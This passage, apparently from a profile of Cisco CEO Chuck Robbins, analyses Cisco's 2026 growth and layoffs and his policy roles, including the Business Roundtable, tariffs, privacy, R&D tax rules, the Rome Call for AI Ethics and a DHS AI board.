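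The breadth of Cisco's orders is good evidence for Robbins. In the quarter to July 2026, product orders rose 35 percent, or 25 percent excluding hyperscalers. Most of the growth in the November forecast would also have to come from sales other than AI equipment for hyperscalers. Robbins said $9 billion of AI revenue would be 12 percent of the fiscal 2027 total, which implies a total of about $75 billion, nearly $12 billion more than in fiscal 2026. Hyperscalers' AI equipment would supply about $5 billion of that increase. Cisco's recent forecasts have also been too low. In November 2025 it expected revenue of $60.2 billion to $61 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Cisco* (2025), but it took in $63.3 billion.

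It is harder to say how much of this is new demand and how much is next year's purchases made early. Orders for data center switches rose 40 percent in the quarter to April 2026, and Channel Dive attributed part of the increase to customers who hurried their purchases because memory chips were scarce. The shortages of the early 2020s also filled Cisco's order book, and revenue then fell in fiscal 2024. Growth in networking orders has already slowed from 40 percent in the July quarter to a still very fast 28 percent in the October quarter.

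Cisco's August accounts show that inventories rose 80 percent in a year, to $5.7 billion. Building up stock is sensible when parts are scarce, but it can lead to losses if orders stop, as in 2001, when Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock. Financing receivables, the money that customers owe Cisco under loans, leases and similar arrangements, rose 28 percent, to $8.3 billion, with nearly all of the increase in the last quarter. Cisco is in much better shape than it was in 2001, but it is again lending more to customers during a boom.

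Investors had doubts as well. Morgan Stanley lowered its rating on the stock from Overweight to Equal-Weight a week before the November results, according to EconoTimes' *Cisco's Fiscal First-Quarter Results Were Scheduled for Nov. 12* (2026). Wheatley reported fears that data center construction would slow after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and that higher borrowing costs would hurt debt-financed projects. The shares barely moved after the results, even though Cisco had beaten expectations and raised its forecast.

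Fiscal 2027 looks fairly safe, given the orders already placed. Robbins's claim that the wave of replacements will be "multi-year" is still a prediction, and his company sells the equipment. The wave will also end eventually, because customers who have just replaced their whole network won't need to do it again for years.

### Job cuts and his advice about AI

Cisco has cut jobs repeatedly under Robbins. It announced cuts of up to 5,500 jobs in August 2016, about 5 percent of its staff in February 2024 and another 7 percent that August. Business Insider's *Cisco's new CEO just said something that could make employees wary* put the workforce at about 71,000 in 2015. Despite the cuts, it has grown to more than 80,000 in 2026, partly through acquisitions.

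On May 13, 2026, Robbins told employees in an email, which Cisco published on its blog, that the company would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs, under 5 percent of its workforce. The email opened by reporting record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion. Most notices would go out from the next day. Robbins wrote that the companies that win in AI would be those with the discipline to keep moving investment to where demand is strongest, and he listed chips, optics, security and employees' own use of AI as areas for investment. Departing employees would get part of their annual bonus, help finding work and a year of free courses. Human Resources Online reported that Cisco expected the restructuring to cost up to $1 billion before tax.

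Later notices make Cisco's 2026 layoff total easy to miscount. In June Cisco disclosed 471 layoffs in California, with software engineers the hardest hit. *Cisco To Lay Off 471 Workers In California, Software Engineers Hit Hardest* (Kovar, 2026) noted that these employees were to be notified on May 14, so they appear to belong to the 4,000. On November 19, California received notices of another 182 cuts in San Jose and Milpitas, effective January 19, 2027. *Cisco To Cut Another 182 Jobs In California Amid Surging AI-Driven Revenue* (Narcisi, 2026) called them the third round of the year but said it was unclear whether they were part of the May plan. A Cisco spokesperson told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS that the latest restructuring affected less than 1 percent of staff, in selected roles and locations worldwide (*思科2026年第三轮裁员*, 2026). One percent would be at least 800 people, so the full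 number may be well above 182.

Between these announcements, however, Robbins advised other leaders that the most innovative companies "shouldn't view" AI "as a cost-reduction efficiency play". He said this in an interview with *Inc.*, which Burleigh (2026) reported in September in *Cisco CEO warns workers who worry about change*. A company could use AI to do the same work with perhaps 20 percent fewer people, he said, but he preferred keeping everyone and doing 20 percent more. He said he was making up the 20 percent figure.

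The advice and the layoffs do not strictly contradict each other. Robbins explained the layoffs, on CNBC and elsewhere, as a "rapid reallocation of resources" toward faster-growing products, and he never said that AI was doing the work of the people he let go. A company that needs chip designers cannot easily retrain a director of sales operations. But an employee laid off in May had reason to find the September advice galling.

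Critics doubt the explanation for the layoffs. Ars Technica's *Cisco announces record revenue and 4,000 layoffs in the same day* (2026) focused on the contrast between the email's praise for staff and the job cuts. In DevOps Paradox's *Are Layoffs Really Because of AI?* (2026), podcast co-host Viktor Farcic argued that a public company needs a reason for layoffs that won't make it look weak, and that AI is the current one. He accepts that AI causes some layoffs and thinks large companies should cut staff from time to time, but he objects to using AI as an excuse. His co-host, Darin Pope, pointed out that Cisco's shares rose 16 percent in after-hours trading that day, and that its finance chief had told analysts that savings were not the motive.

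Cisco's accounts partly support the critics. The company spent $6.1 billion on share buybacks in fiscal 2026, so it could have paid for more chip and optics work without laying anyone off. Research and development spending rose by less than 3 percent that year, to $9.6 billion, while revenue rose by 12 percent. However, that total would not show any shift from software to chips within the research budget, and the California layoffs disclosed in June took effect less than two weeks before the fiscal year ended. If Robbins did move the money, the increase should appear in the accounts for fiscal 2027.

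## Robbins in business policy, from immigration to AI ethics

While running Cisco, Robbins has worked on public policy, mostly through the Business Roundtable, a Washington association of chief executives of large US companies that lobbies on economic policy. He joined it in 2015, led its immigration committee from 2018 to 2020, and has chaired the association since January 2024. He has also signed a Vatican statement on AI ethics for Cisco, advised the US government on AI, and served on several outside boards.

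### How the Business Roundtable works

The Business Roundtable has more than 200 chief executives as members. It says their companies "support one in four American jobs", a loose phrase that presumably includes jobs at suppliers as well as the companies' own staff. WRAL TechWire's *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins to be new chair of Business Roundtable* (2023) called it a business lobbying organization. In April 2024, under Robbins, it also sued to stop a federal ban on noncompete agreements, contracts that keep employees from leaving for a competitor.

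The Roundtable's members elect one of their own as chair, and he continues to run his own company. The chief executive works for the association and manages its staff, a job Joshua Bolten held for most of Robbins's time as chair. By mid-September 2026 the Roundtable had appointed Kristen Silverberg to succeed Bolten, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Congratulates Josh Bolten and Kristen Silverberg, Business Roundtable* (2026). Her appointment did not affect Robbins's position as chair.

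Policy committees, each led by a member, work out the association's positions, and its board of directors sets the priorities. For 2026 there are ten committees, on subjects such as tax, trade, immigration and technology, and the board has 27 members, all of them company heads except Bolten. Silverberg, then Bolten's deputy, said in the LEADERS interview *The Voice Of America's Leading CEOs In Washington* that the members come to Washington four times a year to meet policymakers, and called them "a very potent force" when they speak together. During the 2024 campaign the members hosted Donald Trump, JD Vance and Tim Walz.

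Because the association speaks for so many companies, its statements are poor evidence of what Robbins thinks. In March 2026, for example, it commented on the Trump administration's framework for a national AI law, and in June it commented on an executive order about AI and cybersecurity. Its staff issued both statements, and Adena Friedman, the head of the stock exchange company Nasdaq, leads the technology committee.

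### Immigration

Robbins led the immigration committee from January 2018 to December 2020. A few months into his term, the Trump administration began separating migrant children from parents who had crossed the border illegally. In a statement for the Roundtable on June 19, 2018, Robbins urged the administration to end the separations immediately and called them "cruel and contrary to American values". He also praised members of both parties who were working on immigration reform. The next day, Fortune ran a story about why he had challenged the president, with his words "This is a fundamental issue" in the headline.

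President Trump signed an order to stop the separations that same day, June 20. Robbins deserves little credit, since religious leaders, doctors and many Republicans were also protesting.

The statement is still unusual among his public positions because Cisco had little to gain from it. Many technology companies depend on visas for skilled foreign workers, but this policy affected families at the Mexican border. Robbins was also criticizing an administration that was then drawing up tariffs on Chinese-made goods, including the kind of equipment Cisco imports. He may have been thinking partly of his employees, many of whom are immigrants, though that is a much weaker motive than financial gain.

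The Roundtable's other work on immigration was more closely tied to its members' business. That August, Fortune reported that business leaders had warned that immigration policy threatened "substantial harm on U.S. competitiveness". A company that recruits engineers from abroad has an obvious stake in that argument, though it may well be right.

### Privacy, tariffs and tax

When the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, came into force in 2018, Robbins called for more regulation and said the technology industry should help educate regulators. In February 2019 he called for a comprehensive US privacy law and described privacy as "a fundamental human right".

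He was asking for regulation of his own industry, but it would have burdened some companies more than others. Cisco earns its money from equipment, software and support, while internet companies that sell advertising depend on collecting personal data. A strict law could threaten their main business but require mostly paperwork from Cisco. Business Insider described his proposal as a spear thrown at those companies. California had passed its own law in 2018, and a federal law could spare Cisco from following a different one in each state if Congress wrote it to override state laws. Cisco also sells security products, so it gains when its customers have to protect data more carefully.

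Robbins could therefore support the proposal at little cost to Cisco, though that doesn't make it a bad proposal. Congress was still working on privacy legislation seven years later, in April 2026, when the Roundtable and other business associations welcomed a federal bill.

On trade, Robbins opposed a plan to raise tariffs on many Chinese goods from 10 percent to 25 percent, warning in January 2019 that the increase would force companies to cut research and development. Importers, including Cisco, pay the tariffs. On a hypothetical switch from China with a customs value of $4,000, Cisco would owe $400 at 10 percent and $1,000 at 25 percent. It would have to cover the extra $600 by charging customers more, accepting less profit, pressing its suppliers for lower prices, moving production to another country or cutting costs such as research.

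So research cuts were only one possible result, and "force" was too strong. But they were probably the result most likely to worry the administration, because it had justified the tariffs partly as a way to protect American technology from China. Robbins's basic objection was still sound. Most economists expect a tariff on parts and equipment to raise costs for the domestic companies that buy them, and Cisco shared this interest with many of its customers.

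The tax treatment of research was worth a great deal to Cisco because its research budget was large. Before 2022, US companies could deduct research spending from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. The 2017 tax law required them, from 2022, to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and fifteen years for research abroad.

For a company that spends $100 million on research at home and pays the 21 percent federal rate, the old rule cut that year's tax bill by $21 million. Under the new rule the company could deduct only a tenth of the spending in the first year, because the law started the clock at mid-year:

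- First-year tax saving: $100 million × 10% × 21% = $2.1 million
- Left for the next five years: $21 million − $2.1 million = $18.9 million

The total is the same, but the company has to wait for most of it. The difference is largest in the first few years and for companies whose research budgets are growing.

The tax law of July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for research in the United States. The Business Roundtable lobbied hard for the law, which also contained many other business tax cuts. Its *All Statements* page has seven statements supporting the bill between May 12 and July 1, 2025, roughly one for each stage of its passage through Congress. Robbins was chair throughout, but his own comments on the Roundtable's plans that year were much more general. The announcement of the 2025 board quoted him on policies that "enable growth, innovation and job creation" (Business Roundtable,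 2025). He presumably supported the research deduction, but the association ran the campaign for it.

### Chair of the Roundtable

The members elected Robbins on September 14, 2023, to succeed Mary Barra, the head of General Motors. Bolten called him a pragmatic leader "who knows how to work with policymakers on both sides of the aisle", according to Business Roundtable (2023).

His term was to last two years from January 1, 2024. But the association listed him as chair when it announced its 2026 board on January 9, and its website still did in July. A third year has a recent precedent, since Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was chair from 2017 to 2019.

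The Business Roundtable does not seem to have named a chair for 2027. Its *All Press Releases* list includes no announcement of a successor up to August 2026, but this proves little, because the association announced both Barra and Robbins in September of the year before they started. There also seems to have been no news of a successor since then. Robbins may be staying for a fourth year, or the association may be late in announcing a successor.

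Business Roundtable (2026) quoted Robbins on four priorities for the year: faster construction permits, a successful review of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, "responsible AI solutions that benefit society", and a skilled workforce. Immigration was not among them. Faster permits would help Cisco fairly directly, because its largest AI customers need permission to build data centers and the power lines that supply them.

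The phrase about AI is roughly as specific as Robbins has been on AI policy in 2025 and 2026. It leaves open whether he wants Congress to license large models, override state AI laws or leave the industry alone. He was much clearer on privacy in 2019, when he said Congress should pass a law.

The chair's post also brings access to government. The White House picked the Roundtable to lead business engagement while the US hosts the G20, the group of large economies, according to Fox Business' *Business Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20*. The association plans to bring more than 120 members to an event at Trump National Doral, the president's Florida golf resort, on December 12, 2026, two days before the leaders' summit begins. Administration officials called the traditional business forum, the B20, "cumbersome" and "bureaucratic". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has historically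 organized the B20 in the United States, said it would still hold one in November.

The planned topics are deregulation, energy and innovation, which suit both the administration and most of the members. The arrangement gives the chief executives direct access to governments but also a reason to be careful about criticizing their host, and Robbins has much more of that access to lose than he did in 2018.

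### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On April 24, 2024, Robbins met Pope Francis and then signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on Cisco's behalf. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that works on ethical questions in science and medicine, launched the voluntary statement in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Newsday (2024) carried an Associated Press report of the ceremony.

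The statement has six principles, listed below in shortened form. The summary on the Rome Call's website, *The call*, uses different and sometimes stricter terms than the original, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020).

| Principle | Original text | Website summary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand them |
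| Inclusion | AI must take account of everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | AI must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility ("accountability" on the website) | People who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | AI must not follow or create bias |
| Reliability | AI must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable |
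| Security and privacy | AI must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

The two versions also differ on what signatories promise. According to the website, they "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, whereas in the original the sponsors only express a desire to work together to promote them. Neither version sets a deadline or requires companies to report on their progress, and the original has no provision for inspections or penalties. Cisco would risk at most embarrassment under the Rome Call if it sold an AI system that nobody could explain.

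At the signing, Robbins said the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology must rest on trust, according to the Vatican's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). If the principles already matched Cisco's beliefs, signing did not oblige the company to change anything. His short statement also covered the infrastructure and security products that Cisco was building for "the AI revolution". Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president, said that "from now on" they would look at how to combine Cisco's existing commitments with the principles. That sounds like a plan for follow-up, but he gave no details. That July, Cisco repeated Robbins's statement in *In Hiroshima, a call for peaceful, ethical AI*, an article about a conference in Japan.

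Kahn (2020) had anticipated these weaknesses four years earlier in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, writing that critics might find the Rome Call vague, impractical and short of ways to enforce it. It did not specify, for instance, whether an AI system should be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affects. Researchers also disagreed about how to measure reliability. Some of the most effective systems are hard for anyone to interpret, so the first principle might rule out nothing if read loosely but could rule out useful medical tools if read strictly.

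The best defense of the Rome Call is that it was never meant to replace law. It encourages "new forms of regulation", especially for technologies such as facial recognition that pose a higher risk to human rights. A signatory that fought every such rule would look inconsistent. According to the website, signatories also ask for AI that is not aimed solely at profit or the gradual replacement of workers. This fits Robbins's later remark that he would rather use AI to do more work than to employ fewer people. These commitments slightly limit what he can comfortably say in public.

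Other companies have continued to sign, including Salesforce, which sells business software, in October 2025. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) also named Qualcomm among the earlier signatories. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's new president, said then that the point was to turn ethics into practice. Each company could easily start by publishing a yearly report on what it had changed.

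### A government board and other seats

Two days after the Vatican ceremony, the US Department of Homeland Security named Robbins to its new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The department created the board under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and communications networks. Its 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials.

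In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board's advice, that divided responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees at the same time. Robbins lost his seat along with the other members, after the board had lasted about nine months.

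Cisco's biography of Robbins lists his current outside roles. He has been a director of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, since 2017. He sits on the board of the US-Saudi Business Council and is chairman emeritus of the US-Japan Business Council. He also belongs to the World Economic Forum's International Business Council and to a group of chief executives at the American Heart Association.

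The BlackRock seat raises the clearest conflict of interest. Robbins helps oversee BlackRock's management, and BlackRock's funds are among Cisco's largest shareholders, so BlackRock has votes on his re-election and on proposals for an independent chair at Cisco. BlackRock's stated policy is to have an outside firm cast its votes at companies run by its own directors, which deals with most of the problem. The two country councils are simpler because they promote trade with places where Cisco sells equipment, which is the reason a chief executive would be expected to join them.

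Robbins has also been a trustee of the Ford Foundation, a large American charity. An August 2026 copy of his Cisco biography doesn't mention this. He may have stepped down, or Cisco may have left the role out to save space, as company biographies often do.

### Expertise and self-interest

Critics argue that executives use roles like these to get favorable rules and to look responsible without changing much. This view has some support. In August 2021, Fortune reported that, according to researchers, leading chief executives had not kept the promises in a Roundtable letter. Kahn noted that some critics had similarly accused the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included Microsoft and IBM, of using its influence to weaken government regulation.

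The case for consulting executives is that officials need their knowledge. A government that wants to protect hospitals or power companies from attack has to understand how their networks are built, how long old equipment stays in use and what replacing it costs. Cisco makes much of that equipment. Few civil servants have Robbins's experience of starting out as a programmer and then spending years hearing from partners and customers what goes wrong when they install it.

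The subjects Robbins knows well tend to be ones in which Cisco has a commercial interest. He could tell an official which old routers are dangerous, but Cisco would benefit from selling the replacements. His advice might be correct, but the official would still need to have it checked by someone with no product to sell. The Homeland Security board was better designed for this than the Roundtable is, because the board's members included people with no stake in the sale.

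On most issues, Robbins's positions are about what one would expect from any capable head of Cisco. Lower tariffs and an immediate deduction for research both saved the company money, and a privacy law would have hurt other companies more than Cisco. His statement on family separation is the main exception and the best evidence that he has sometimes used these posts for something besides Cisco's business.
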